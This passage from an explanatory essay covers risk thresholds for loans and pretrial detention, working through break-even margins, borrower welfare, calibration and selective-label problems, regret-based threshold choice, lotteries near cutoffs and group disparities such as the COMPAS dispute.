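| $15,000 | 11% | 13.3% | $245 |
| $20,000 | 15% | 13.6% | −$200 |

The applicant would pass the threshold for $15,000, but the lender would make more by offering $10,000. Passing a threshold means only that a loan is better for the lender than no loan, so a lender that can offer several amounts has to compare them with each other.

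To fill in the second column, the lender needs to know how likely the same person would be to default on loans of different sizes. Past data may not show this. If people who borrowed $20,000 defaulted more often than people who borrowed $5,000, the larger payments may have caused some of the defaults, but people already in financial difficulty may also have asked for larger loans. The lender has reason to think a smaller loan would lower this woman's risk only if the larger payments caused some of the defaults.

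### Loan terms as treatments

In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination*, Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue that the loan amount and duration are part of the lender's decision, because the lender controls them. They say many fairness studies make a related mistake by grouping these terms with the applicant's income and savings, as if they too were facts about the applicant. In the treatment function, the loan terms belong to *t*, the treatment, and not to *m*, the applicant's merit.

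A study that looks only at approvals can miss unequal treatment in loan amounts. Majumdar and colleagues analysed 2017 mortgage data from New York and estimated that women would have received about $29,000 more if the lender had treated them as men. About $6,700 of that difference came directly from sex, and the rest came through other characteristics such as income. Changing the loan amounts would have had little effect on whether the lender and applicant agreed on a loan.

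They also estimated whether different terms would have changed repayment, using two other lending datasets, Home Credit and German Credit. They used a causal model to work out the terms each man would have received as a woman, then predicted whether he would have repaid under those terms. The women's terms were more cautious. In German Credit, the typical loan became 243 Deutschmarks smaller and almost a month shorter.

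With these terms, 8.0% of the men in German Credit who defaulted would have repaid, and 1.0% of the men who repaid would have defaulted. In a group of 100 men of whom 30 defaulted, the terms would have prevented about 2.4 defaults and caused 0.7. In Home Credit, 2.3% of defaulters would have repaid and no repayers would have defaulted.

| Men's loans, compared with the original terms | Lender's loss in a default | Borrower's expected interest |
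|---|---|---|
| Home Credit | 1.5% lower | 7.3% lower |
| German Credit | 19% lower | 21% lower |

Some of the benefit that the paper presents for both sides is arithmetic. A smaller, shorter loan leaves the lender with less to lose and the borrower with less interest to pay, even if nobody's behaviour changes. A borrower who needed the full amount may not be better off with less. The repayment estimates assume that the data include everything that affected both the loan terms and repayment, so they could be wrong if loan officers knew things that aren't in the files. Offering the new terms to small groups of real borrowers, as Majumdar and colleagues suggest, would be a good check.

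Loan duration involves a similar trade-off. At an annual interest rate of 10%, a $10,000 loan costs about $461 a month over two years or $212 a month over five. The lower payment may prevent a default, but the longer term raises total interest from about $1,070 to $2,750 and adds three years in which the borrower could default.

Past loan terms can also distort a risk score. If a lender gave some borrowers loans that were too large, their defaults make similar people look riskier than they are. Majumdar and colleagues propose averaging each person's predicted risk over a fair range of terms. That makes sense for a score that many lenders will use, which should describe the borrower and not an earlier lender's choices. A lender deciding on a particular loan still needs the risk of default under the terms it plans to offer.

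### Charging more instead of refusing

The interest rate is another term that the lender controls. Instead of fixing the margin and calculating the acceptable risk, the lender can take the risk as given and solve for the margin at which it breaks even:

*m* = (*pd* + *F/A*)/(1 − *p*).

| Predicted risk | Break-even margin, $2,000 loan | Break-even margin, $20,000 loan |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10.7% | 5.8% |
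| 20% | 21.3% | 15.6% |
| 40% | 48.3% | 40.8% |

The lender would refuse the woman with an 8% risk of default a $2,000 loan at a margin of 10%, but could lend to her at 10.7%. Taken literally, the formula gives no reason to refuse anyone, because a high enough margin can offset any risk below 100%.

Charging a higher rate to cover a higher risk can fail because the rate itself affects the risk. A higher rate means larger payments, and it may put off careful borrowers more than desperate ones. Suppose a lender needs a 15.6% margin on a $20,000 loan to a borrower with a 20% risk of default, and charging it raises the risk to 25%. The lender now needs a margin of 20.7%, and if that raises the risk to 30%, it needs 26.4%. If the risk keeps rising like this, no rate covers the losses, and the lender has to refuse the loan.

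Charging riskier applicants more still treats people near the threshold less abruptly than refusing them does. Of 100 applicants with a 20% risk of default, 80 would repay, but a lender with a fixed margin of 10% would refuse them all. If the lender charges the break-even margin instead, those 80 each get their $20,000 loan but pay $3,125 to cover the fixed costs and the losses on the 20 who default. Many would prefer this to getting no loan.

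Better predictions can also move inequality from approvals to interest rates. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) cites a study of machine learning in the mortgage market by Fuster and colleagues (2022), which found that better predictions can expand credit overall while widening the gap in interest rates between racial groups. A regulator who checked only approval rates would miss the wider gap.

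Legal limits on interest rates restore a maximum acceptable risk. If a cap limits the margin to 15%, the highest acceptable risk is 19.3% for a $20,000 loan and 13.3% for a $2,000 loan, and the lender can't make money on any loan below about $670. A cap protects borrowers from very high prices, but it excludes more people who want small loans, because those loans need a higher margin to cover the fixed cost.

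### Counting the borrower's gains and losses

All these thresholds maximise the lender's profit. *d* and *m* don't include the borrower's own losses and gains. The borrower may lose a home, savings or access to future credit after a default, or may gain much more from the loan than the interest they pay.

Let *b* be the borrower's gain per dollar if they repay, after paying interest, and *h* the borrower's net harm per dollar if they default. The loan is good for the borrower, on average, when *p* < *b*/(*b* + *h*). It is good for the two of them together when

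*p* < (*m* + *b* − *F/A*)/(*m* + *b* + *d* + *h*).

Suppose *h* is 0.80 for a $20,000 loan. One borrower wants to pay for a holiday and would gain little, so *b* is 0.05. Another needs a van to start work, so *b* is 0.30.

| Loan | Lender's threshold | Borrower's threshold | Threshold for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 13.6% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| Van | 13.6% | 27.3% | 21.9% |

When the borrower's gains and losses are counted too, the lender's threshold is too high for the holiday loan and too low for the van loan. At a 10% risk of default, the lender would profit from the holiday loan, but the borrower could expect to lose more than the lender gained. At an 18% risk, the lender would refuse the van loan even though the borrower would gain more than the lender would lose. If the lender cannot charge enough to cover its loss, a public guarantee could make such loans possible.

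Adding up the two sides' gains and losses can approve a loan that is bad for the borrower, as with the holiday loan at a risk of 8%, which passes only because of the lender's profit. A stricter rule would require a loan to pass the lender's test and the borrower's test separately. This seems closer to the purpose of consumer protection, since it's hard to see why a lender's profit should justify a loan that is likely to make the borrower worse off.

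The case for refusing someone a loan in their own interest is strongest when they underestimate their risk of default, and weaker when they understand it and have no better option. One objection to such refusals is that adults can judge for themselves whether a loan is worth the risk. Borrowers know more than lenders about what the money is for, but lenders often know more about how many similar people have defaulted, and have little reason to mention this if they profit anyway. Someone whom a bank refuses may also turn to a more expensive lender, and then the refusal does not protect them.

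Refusal can also make the next application harder. Fang and colleagues point out that people may need credit to improve the finances that lenders judge them on. They used mortgage data to measure the smallest changes, for instance in income or debt, that refused applicants would need to make to get approved. They then adjusted the lending model to reduce a gap between men and women in the size of these changes. One version cut the gap by more than half and left the lender's expected and unexpected losses about the same, though its return on capital fell. Another cut the gap by more than 90% but raised losses.

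Some of the harm a default does to the borrower, such as a damaged credit record, may be nearly the same for a small loan as for a large one. If that harm is equivalent to losing $2,000, it equals 100% of a $2,000 loan but 10% of a $20,000 loan. The borrower's risk threshold would then be lower for small loans, as the lender's is, but for a different reason.

### Rules on loan size and deposits

European law has recently moved towards checking small loans more carefully. The *Directive on credit agreements for consumers* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2023) replaces 2008 rules that excluded loans below €200 or above €75,000. It covers loans up to €100,000, with no minimum, and includes interest-free credit and most "buy now, pay later" schemes. It applies from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225*. A separate directive covers loans secured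 on a home.

The directive requires a creditor to assess, in the consumer's interest, whether the consumer can repay before it lends. The information it uses must be "necessary and proportionate to the nature, duration, value and risks of the credit". The size of the loan therefore affects how much the lender has to find out, but the directive sets no lower risk threshold for larger loans. Matching the check to the loan size makes economic sense, because a detailed check costs about the same for any loan but prevents more expensive mistakes on a large one. At a 10% margin, a lender earns €15 on a €150 purchase, and a €5 check would use up a third of that.

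The directive allows a loan only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is "likely" to meet the obligations, but it doesn't give a probability. If "likely" meant more likely than not, the threshold for the risk of default would be 50%, far above what most lenders could afford, so the requirement to act in the consumer's interest probably matters more than that word. A lender must also reassess the borrower before significantly increasing the amount, which is consistent with the possibility that a larger loan raises the risk of default.

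Member states can add stricter limits. The directive mentions caps on loan size relative to the borrower's income or the property's value, and it calls for measures such as interest rate caps to prevent excessive charges. In Finland, sellers now generally have to check whether a customer can afford even "zero-interest" car finance (Demokraatti, *Velaksi ostaminen muuttui nyt*, 2026). Finland's consumer authority warned that delayed payments and instalments can make people less clear about their own finances, which supports checking loans that look harmless because they are free.

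In the United States, the best-known thresholds for mortgages are minimum credit scores. Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, used to require a score of at least 620 for loans assessed by its automated system, Desktop Underwriter. It removed this minimum for new applications from 16 November 2025 (Fannie Mae, 2025). WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025) reports that Freddie Mac, the other large government-backed buyer, had already made a similar change.

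Even without a minimum credit score, Desktop Underwriter still applies its own minimum standard of credit risk, based on how the applicant handles credit now and has handled it in the past. In MPA's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*, the housing regulator Bill Pulte called the change a "small or nothing deal for underwriting". Its main advantage is that an applicant with a score of 619 no longer fails automatically for being one point below the minimum. A large deposit reduces the loss given default, but it may still not make up for a very poor credit record.

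Some minimum credit scores have depended on the deposit. In 2010 the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for many buyers with small deposits, began to require a score of at least 580 for a deposit of 3.5%, but accepted scores from 500 to 579 with a deposit of 10%. This is consistent with the lender's rule, because a larger deposit lowers *d* and so raises the acceptable *p*.

Other minimum scores have depended on how many properties the borrower finances. Fannie Mae required a score of 720 from people buying a second home or investment property who would then have seven to ten financed properties, which made sense as a way to limit the loss from one person's default. Pennymac's *Fannie Mae Minimum Credit Score Updates* says that Fannie Mae removed this minimum in the same November 2025 update but kept a minimum of 620 for RefiNow, a refinancing programme.

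## Errors in the prediction and people close to the threshold

The lender in the earlier example accepted a default risk of up to 7.1% on a $2,000 loan and up to 13.6% on a $20,000 loan. These thresholds lead to good decisions only if a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a default rate of about 10% among both small and large loans. A model can be well calibrated across all applicants and still be miscalibrated for every loan size.

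### Right on average, wrong in both contexts

Suppose 1,000 applicants have a predicted risk of 10%, and 100 of them would default. Half want $2,000 and half want $20,000. The model ignores the size of the loan, although larger payments are harder to keep up. (The figures are invented.)

| Loan | Applicants | Would default | Actual risk | Threshold | Decision at a predicted 10% | Better decision |
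|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 500 | 25 | 5% | 7.1% | Refuse | Approve |
| $20,000 | 500 | 75 | 15% | 13.6% | Approve | Refuse |

The lender makes the wrong choice for both groups. Its false positives are the 475 people who would have repaid a small loan, and its false negatives are the 75 who default on a large one. It gives up an expected profit of $30 on each small loan and loses an average of $200 on each large loan. A single threshold of 12% would have done better because it would at least have approved the small loans. Thresholds that vary by context can make decisions worse if the model is wrong within each context.

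To find this error, the lender has to sort past borrowers by predicted risk and loan size, then compare predictions with outcomes in each group. A court has to do the same with risk scores and offence types. California Courts' *SB 36* (2024) responds to a state law that requires courts to report the accuracy of their risk tools by offence type, among other things. The report measures accuracy by the share of people who came to court and the share who had no new charge. Those rates test calibration only when someone compares them with the predicted risk, because a low appearance rate for drug charges is not an error if the tool predicted it.

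Some offence types have no suitable prediction. According to *Exploring the Relationship of Domestic Violence Charges on Release and Detention Decision-Making*, pretrial tools typically predict missed hearings, any new arrest or any violent arrest, but not a new arrest for domestic violence. Corrective Services NSW, the prison and probation agency of New South Wales, concluded that general tools performed too inconsistently to be the main measure of this risk. It thought they might help identify lower-risk people, so that staff could give the others a more specific assessment.

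### Outcomes that nobody observes

A court can't learn whether people would reoffend without releasing them, and a bank can't learn whether people would repay without lending to them. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) tested the PSA on 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico, but had to leave out everyone who stayed in jail until their case ended.

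Suppose 100 defendants have the same score and the court releases 60, of whom 12 (20%) are arrested again. If the court had released the other 40 too, the rearrest rate for the whole group could have been anywhere from 12% (if none of the 40 were arrested) to 52% (if all of them were). The court can't tell from these figures whether the group's risk is above or below a 20% threshold. The 60 may be safer than the 40, because judges know things that the score leaves out.

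*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains when researchers can fill this gap. If the records include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, and every kind of defendant had some chance of release, researchers can estimate the rate for everyone. If judges saw more than the records show, researchers may be able to estimate only a range for it.

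Comparing judges can narrow the range. If cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, of whom 20 are arrested again, then releasing all 100 would have led to a rearrest rate of between 20% and 30%. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) derives ranges for what would have happened if New York City had released every defendant.

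Another approach, in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), is to predict the missing outcomes with a second model. But that model can make the same mistake if it learns only from accepted people.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research on lending showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate how accurate a model is for all applicants. Retraining may not help. In a simple example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the decision-maker accepts only one type of person, and everyone of that type has the same outcome. Retraining on these people pushes the model to its most extreme allowed setting, and the decision-maker never gets the data on the other type that could correct it.

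### Arrests, crimes and mixed outcomes

Courts want to predict crimes, but their data usually record arrests. With *K* = 20, the threshold is 0.20 for an assault with *H* = 100 and 0.40 for a theft with *H* = 50. Suppose the police arrest half of the people who commit the assault but only a fifth of those who commit the theft. A 0.20 risk of committing the assault then corresponds to a 0.10 risk of arrest, and a 0.40 risk of committing the theft to a 0.08 risk of arrest. If the court uses predicted arrests, it has to lower its thresholds to these values, which puts the threshold for theft below the one for assault even though the theft does half as much harm.

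Arrests of innocent people cause the opposite error. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that designers often predict arrests for violent crime rather than arrests for any crime, because they expect these to match actual offending more closely than arrests for minor crimes do. This is less of a problem for lenders, who record defaults directly.

Many scores also combine outcomes that do very different amounts of harm. Florida State University (2021) tested a revised version of Virginia's tool in Palm Beach County, Florida, using Virginia's broad measure of "failure", which counts a missed hearing the same as a new arrest. Even a score for new arrests alone can mix serious and trivial crimes. *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026), a study of more than 15,000 people released on felony charges in New Mexico, notes that many studies count serious felonies and petty misdemeanours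 together.

Suppose two defendants each have a 20% risk of failure. The first has an 18% chance of missing a hearing and a 2% chance of committing a violent crime, and the second has a 10% chance of each. If a missed hearing counts as a harm of 10 and a violent crime as a harm of 300, their expected harms are 7.8 and 31. With *K* = 20, the court should release the first and detain the second, even though their risk scores are identical.

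The remedy is to predict each outcome separately. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* describes a tool for King County, where local officials asked for separate predictions for categories such as felony and violent offences.

### Too few cases

Separate predictions for each outcome are harder to check because each outcome is rarer. In Pierce County, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research found that 29.3% of people released before trial had a new arrest, but only 8.3% had one for violence. Fewer than 2% of people scored 5 or 6 on the scale for violence. In a county that assesses 5,000 people, fewer than 100 would score that high. If the court releases 50 of them and 10 have a violent arrest, the observed rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%.

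Dividing these 50 people by offence type would leave only a few in each group. The public may not see the results, because California Courts withhold figures for groups of fewer than 30 people to protect their privacy.

Poor records make this worse. Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 potential cases, but had reliable enough jail data for only two judicial districts. They found that the PSA predicted violence less well than it predicted missed hearings or new arrests in general, and they recommend telling judges more about the uncertainty. Their statistical model lets results vary between courts but pulls the estimates for small courts towards the average. This reduces random error but may hide a real difference in an unusual court.

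### People whom the model cannot tell apart

Another source of error would remain even with unlimited data, because a model uses a finite set of features. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann and colleagues argue that such a model gives the same prediction to everyone who shares those features, although these people differ in other ways. The paper distinguishes a person's own probability of the outcome from the average probability among people with the same recorded features. Even a perfect model would predict only the average, so it would still treat unequal people as equals.

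In the earlier group of 100 people, 30 had a predicted risk of 0.20. Suppose 15 of them have stable housing and a risk of 0.10, while the other 15 do not and have a risk of 0.30. If the model doesn't include housing, a prediction of 0.20 is well calibrated for the 30 as a group but wrong for each of them. With a threshold of 0.15, the court needlessly detains the 15 with stable housing. With a threshold of 0.25, it releases the 15 without stable housing, whom it should detain.

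Under a threshold rule, a prediction error changes the decision only for people whose own probability and predicted risk are on opposite sides of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.20, someone whose own probability is 0.12 gets the same decision from a prediction of 0.10. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that almost everyone gets unfair treatment, but they assume in their proof that any difference in probability should change the treatment, so their argument is weaker for a threshold rule.

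Nobody can check the predictions person by person, because each person has only one outcome. Bothmann and colleagues therefore recommend testing calibration in every subgroup that a computer can identify, allowing for small errors.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that a truly individual risk does not exist, because each person belongs to infinitely many groups, each with a different rate. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this isn't really a problem, because people construct probabilities with models and there is no single true value to find.

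On either of these views, a defendant cannot complain that the court got their true risk wrong, but can still complain that it ignored relevant information it could easily have found, such as their housing. People could make the same complaint about a bank that scored them only by postcode. The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness explains that such scores could be well calibrated and still lead the bank to refuse many people who would repay.

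### Choosing a threshold for a model that may be wrong

In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (revised July 2026), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski study how to choose thresholds when the model may be wrong. They compare thresholds that depend on a person's characteristics with a single conventional threshold. Their main example is a doctor who can monitor a patient or operate. The operation removes any disease and has the same side effects whether or not the patient has the disease. A bail decision has the same structure if detention prevents every crime, so the correct threshold is *K/H*.

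They judge each rule by its *regret*, the welfare it loses compared with the decision that would be best if the true risk were known. If *K/H* is 0.20, a crime can be counted as a loss of 1 and a detention as a loss of 0.20. If the true risk is 0.30 and the court releases the defendant, the expected loss is 0.30. Detention would have lost 0.20, so the regret is 0.10. If the true risk is 0.05 and the court detains the defendant, the regret is 0.15. A correct decision has no regret. If the rule would make the wrong decision with only half of the possible datasets, its regret is half as large.

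Since nobody knows the true risks, Dominitz and Manski calculate a rule's regret under every combination of true risks that the decision-maker cannot rule out. The largest of these figures is the rule's *maximum regret*. A rule with a low maximum regret does nearly as well as possible under any of these combinations.

This standard is cautious, and using it for bail can lead to too much detention. If a court has no information and the risk could be anything from 0 to 1, releasing a defendant has a maximum regret of 0.80 and detaining them has a maximum regret of 0.20, so under this standard the court should detain everyone. If the court can narrow the range, it should compare the midpoint with the threshold. For the group whose rate of new arrest was between 12% and 52%, the midpoint is 32%, so the court should detain them. But the range is that wide only because the court detained 40 of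 them before. If it had detained more, the midpoint would usually be closer to 50%, so past detention would help to justify more detention. Anyone who thinks the state must show that detention is necessary should reject this use of the standard.

The standard is more useful for comparing thresholds. With a correct model, unlimited data and the right threshold for each type of person, the maximum regret is zero. A conventional threshold adds regret equal to its distance from the right one. Suppose the right threshold is 0.10 for half of the patients and 0.90 for the other half. Any single threshold between those values has a maximum regret of 0.40, even if the model is perfect. Ignoring the predictions and operating on everyone in the first half and nobody in the second has a maximum regret of 0.10. If the right thresholds are instead 0.20 and 0.40, a single threshold of 0.30 has a maximum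 regret of 0.10, compared with 0.30 for ignoring the predictions.

Dominitz and Manski calculated what happens when the model is wrong, using four equally common types of patient and 194,481 combinations of true risks. The table shows the maximum regret, assuming unlimited data, in a case where the right thresholds are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Ignoring the predictions has a maximum regret of 0.20 if any combination of risks is possible.

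| Prediction | Any risks possible: best single threshold | Any risks possible: right threshold for each type | Risk never falls from one type to the next: best single threshold | Risk never falls: right threshold for each type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct risk for each type | 0.28 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Overall rate for everyone | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Straight-line model | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
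| Logistic model | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Yes-or-no classifier | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If the risks can take any values, every model with a single threshold does worse than ignoring the predictions. Using the right threshold for each type makes a large difference, but the wrong models still do no better than ignoring the predictions. These models become useful when the decision-maker also knows that risk never falls from one type to the next.

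The right threshold for a correct model can be a poor choice for a wrong one. In another case, the right threshold for a correct model was 0.5 for everyone, but the logistic model had a maximum regret of 0.31 at that threshold and 0.26 at 0.6. If risk never falls from one type to the next, a doctor who knows only the overall rate can reduce the maximum regret from 0.25 to 0.08 by using thresholds of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, with the lowest for the riskiest type. The harms are the same for every type, so the lower thresholds for riskier types are there to correct the prediction. A court that made this correction would need to drop it once it had a better model.

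Dominitz and Manski repeated the calculations with samples of only 40 people. With the right thresholds, the correct approach had a maximum regret of 0.04. The wrong models had a much higher maximum regret when any risks were possible, even with unlimited data. Some wrong models did better with 40 people than with unlimited data, because random error sometimes moved a prediction to the correct side of the threshold.

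These are worst cases for four artificial types of patient, and a real court can rule out many of the combinations. Dominitz and Manski have not yet tested models with many features. But the results support checking the model and the threshold together, rather than taking a threshold from one study and a model from another.

### Two people at 19.9% and 20.1%

A court with a threshold of 20% would release a defendant with a predicted risk of 19.9% and jail one at 20.1%. To measure a rate of about 20% to within 0.1 percentage points, researchers would need outcomes for roughly 600,000 similar people. Arnold Ventures developed the PSA from about 750,000 cases of all kinds.

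A medical study shows how much predictions for one person can vary between models. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, varying the statistical method, the definitions and the hospital that supplied the data. They applied all the models to the same 100 patients, with a threshold of 10% for recommending surgery. Even among models trained on 10,000 patients each, an average of 11% disagreed with the majority about a given patient. The middle 95% of predictions for a patient spanned 39 percentage points on average.

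The models ranked patients well, with an average AUC of at least 0.92. Pretrial tools rank people much less well, so their predictions for individuals could be even less stable, although the size of the effect also depends on how common the outcome is and where the threshold lies. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) discusses ways to combine conflicting models or bring them into agreement. These methods make a person's result depend less on which model the court chose, but the combined prediction can still fall just above the threshold.

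A threshold rule treats the two defendants so differently because it has only two possible results. With *H* = 100 and *K* = 20, the expected harm is 19.9 from releasing one and 20.1 from releasing the other, compared with 20 from detaining either. Changing either decision would alter the total harm by only 0.1, so the calculation gives almost no reason to prefer jail or release, even though the difference is enormous for the defendants. This is a good reason to soften the rule near the threshold, where doing so adds little to the total harm.

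### Graded conditions

A court can increase restrictions in steps, from reminders to meetings to close supervision, much as a lender can vary the terms of a loan. According to Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments, New York City began in 2016 to encourage judges to release some defendants under supervision instead of requiring bail. A defendant just above the threshold might have to attend meetings but could keep a job and a home.

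The main objection is that supervision can spread to people whom the court would otherwise have released without conditions. That burdens them, probably with little benefit, because the evidence for pretrial monitoring is weak. A court can limit this by offering supervision only to people above the detention threshold. Each step between levels is also a new threshold, but crossing one that adds a monthly meeting matters less than crossing one that leads to jail.

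### Human review

A court could instead ask a judge to look closely at everyone with a predicted risk between, say, 15% and 25%. Barreñada and colleagues think that predictions should inform medical decisions without dictating them. They also suggest that a model should give no prediction when it has too little data, for example when the prediction is based on the equivalent of fewer than 10 patients.

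Review helps only if the reviewer has useful information that the model lacks. The American Jail Association's article cites research by Lowder and colleagues that found overriding a tool's recommendations reduces accuracy. Reviewers can also lean in one direction. In the Utah trial, judges leaned towards harsher decisions. A court worried about harsher decisions could let reviewers release people just above the threshold but not detain people below it. This rule would not suit a court that expects reviewers to spot dangerous people whom the model has missed.

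### Lotteries

When the evidence can't distinguish between two people, a lottery at least gives them similar chances. Research funders including the European Research Council and the British Academy choose some grants by lottery, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). Their usual method gives every proposal above a minimum standard the same chance. The paper objects that a clearly weaker proposal can then be funded over a stronger one.

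Some funders accept the best proposals, reject the worst and hold a lottery for those in between. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, point out that this replaces one sharp cutoff with two. In data from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, they found that changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. They propose making the chance of selection rise in a straight line, from 0% at one score to 100% at a higher score.

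The table applies these ideas to detention. The last column is a variant that never detains anyone below the threshold.

| Predicted risk | Threshold of 20% | Equal chances from 15% to 25% | Chance rises from 15% to 25% | Chance rises from 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15.1% | 0% | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| 19.9% | 0% | 50% | 49% | 0% |
| 20.1% | 100% | 50% | 51% | 1% |
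| 25.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

Goldberg and colleagues prove that their method's worst-case loss of quality is close to the smallest possible for any equally smooth rule. In the bail example, letting the chance of detention rise gradually between risks of 15% and 25% adds a loss of at most 0.625 per defendant compared with the threshold rule, about 3% of the loss assigned to a detention. The variant that starts at 20% adds up to 2.5, because it releases some people whose risk is well above the threshold.

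*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) also finds that lotteries near the threshold can achieve almost the same benefit as always choosing the highest scorers. In one group of tests, the lotteries reduced the benefit by no more than 0.2 percentage points, though in another the loss reached 4 points.

A lottery does worse if it ignores the score. In *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to make an existing decision rule safer with as few changes as possible. They preserved more of the original decisions by changing those where a change would reduce risk the most than by changing decisions at random. A lottery in which the chance rises with the score partly meets this objection, but some randomness remains.

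For bail, the strongest objection to a lottery is that a court owes a person a reason for jailing them, and losing a lottery is not a reason. Under the rule that starts at 15%, the court would jail some people whom it should release by its own calculation. Starting at 20% avoids this, but chance would still send one defendant with a 25% risk to jail and another with the same risk home. Graded conditions are easier to defend because the court can treat everyone at the same risk the same way.

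Lotteries are easier to justify in lending, where nobody is detained for losing one. A lender that approves a random share of applicants just above its maximum acceptable risk also finds out how many of them repay, which it would not learn if it refused them all.

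## When different thresholds disadvantage a group

A court uses a context-dependent threshold if it detains robbery defendants above a predicted risk of 0.20 and shoplifting defendants above 0.40. A *group-specific threshold* instead varies with a protected attribute such as sex or race, as when a court detains men above 0.20 and women above 0.40. The charge-based rule does not use race, but if one racial group faces robbery charges more often than another, the rule will detain more of its members, even when the two groups are equally likely to reoffend.

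### Two groups and two charges

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 defendants. Within each group and each charge, half of the defendants have a predicted risk of 0.10 and half have a predicted risk of 0.30. Only the mix of charges differs. (The figures are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery charges | 60 | 20 |
| Shoplifting charges | 40 | 80 |
| People with a risk of 0.30 | 50 | 50 |
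| People the court detains | 30 | 10 |
| False positives | 21 | 7 |
| False positives as a share of everyone who would not reoffend | 26% | 9% |

Among defendants with a risk of 0.30, the court detains only those charged with robbery. Someone with that risk therefore has a 60% chance of detention in group A and a 20% chance in group B. If the court openly used a threshold of 0.20 for group A and 0.40 for group B, the chances would be 100% and 0%. The charge-based rule has the same effect, but to a lesser degree.

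Whether this is unfair depends on the reason for having two thresholds. If robbery defendants who reoffend commit crimes that are twice as harmful, the court is applying one limit on expected harm to everybody, and more people in group A exceed it. If the charge reveals little about the next crime, defendants with a risk of 0.30 pose about the same expected harm whatever their charge, and the rule jails more of group A for no good reason. Inkpen and colleagues' data supported a ratio of about 1.45 for violent charges, so a court that assumes a ratio of 2 needs further evidence.

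The charge may reflect unequal treatment. Suppose a shoplifter pushes a guard on the way out. If prosecutors tend to call this robbery when the suspect is from group A and theft when the suspect is from group B, the two thresholds will lead to different detention rates for the same conduct.

An audit that compared only people with the same charge and risk would miss all of this, because the court treats those people identically. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this kind of test *conditional statistical parity*. It requires equal detention rates among people who share certain "legitimate" factors, so its result depends heavily on which factors count as legitimate. If the charge counts, the rule in the example passes. An auditor should therefore also compare overall detention rates and ask what justifies the gap between the thresholds.

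Loan size can have the same effect. Because of its fixed costs, the lender in the earlier example would give an applicant with a 10% risk a $20,000 loan but not a $2,000 one. Suppose that among applicants with this risk, 60% of one group and 20% of another want the small loan, and the rest want the large one. The lender then refuses 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. It could reduce this disparity without knowing anyone's race by processing small loans more cheaply.

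### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about unequal error rates concerns a tool with the same cutoffs for everyone. In 2016 Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with rearrests over two years. They treated scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and 5 to 10 as higher risk. The philosopher Robert Long gives the counts in *Fairness in machine learning*.

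| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No rearrest | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Higher-risk label but no rearrest | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Overall rearrest rate | 51% | 39% |

The false positive rate here is the share of people without a rearrest who had a higher-risk label. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had that label. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have had a low-risk label. These are errors in the label, not in detention, since a judge could still release someone with a score of 5.

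Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both races. Corbett-Davies and colleagues confirmed this. Among defendants with a score of 7, for example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

Both sides had their facts right, but they divided the same errors by different totals. ProPublica took everyone without a rearrest and calculated the share who had a higher-risk label. Northpointe took everyone with a given score and calculated the share who had a rearrest. The figures in the table imply that about 37% of the Black defendants with a higher-risk label had no rearrest, compared with about 41% of the white defendants, so by that measure the label was wrong slightly less often for Black defendants.

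### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

In another invented example, groups C and D each have 100 people, the predictions are well calibrated in both, and the court detains everyone with a predicted risk above 0.40.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People with a risk of 0.60 | 50 | 20 |
| People with a risk of 0.20 | 50 | 80 |
| Would reoffend | 40 | 28 |
| Would not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
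| False positives | 20 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |

In both groups, 40% of the people detained would not have reoffended. But the false positive rate is three times as high in group C. More of its members are above the threshold, so it has more false positives. Fewer of its members would avoid reoffending, so the rate's denominator is also smaller.

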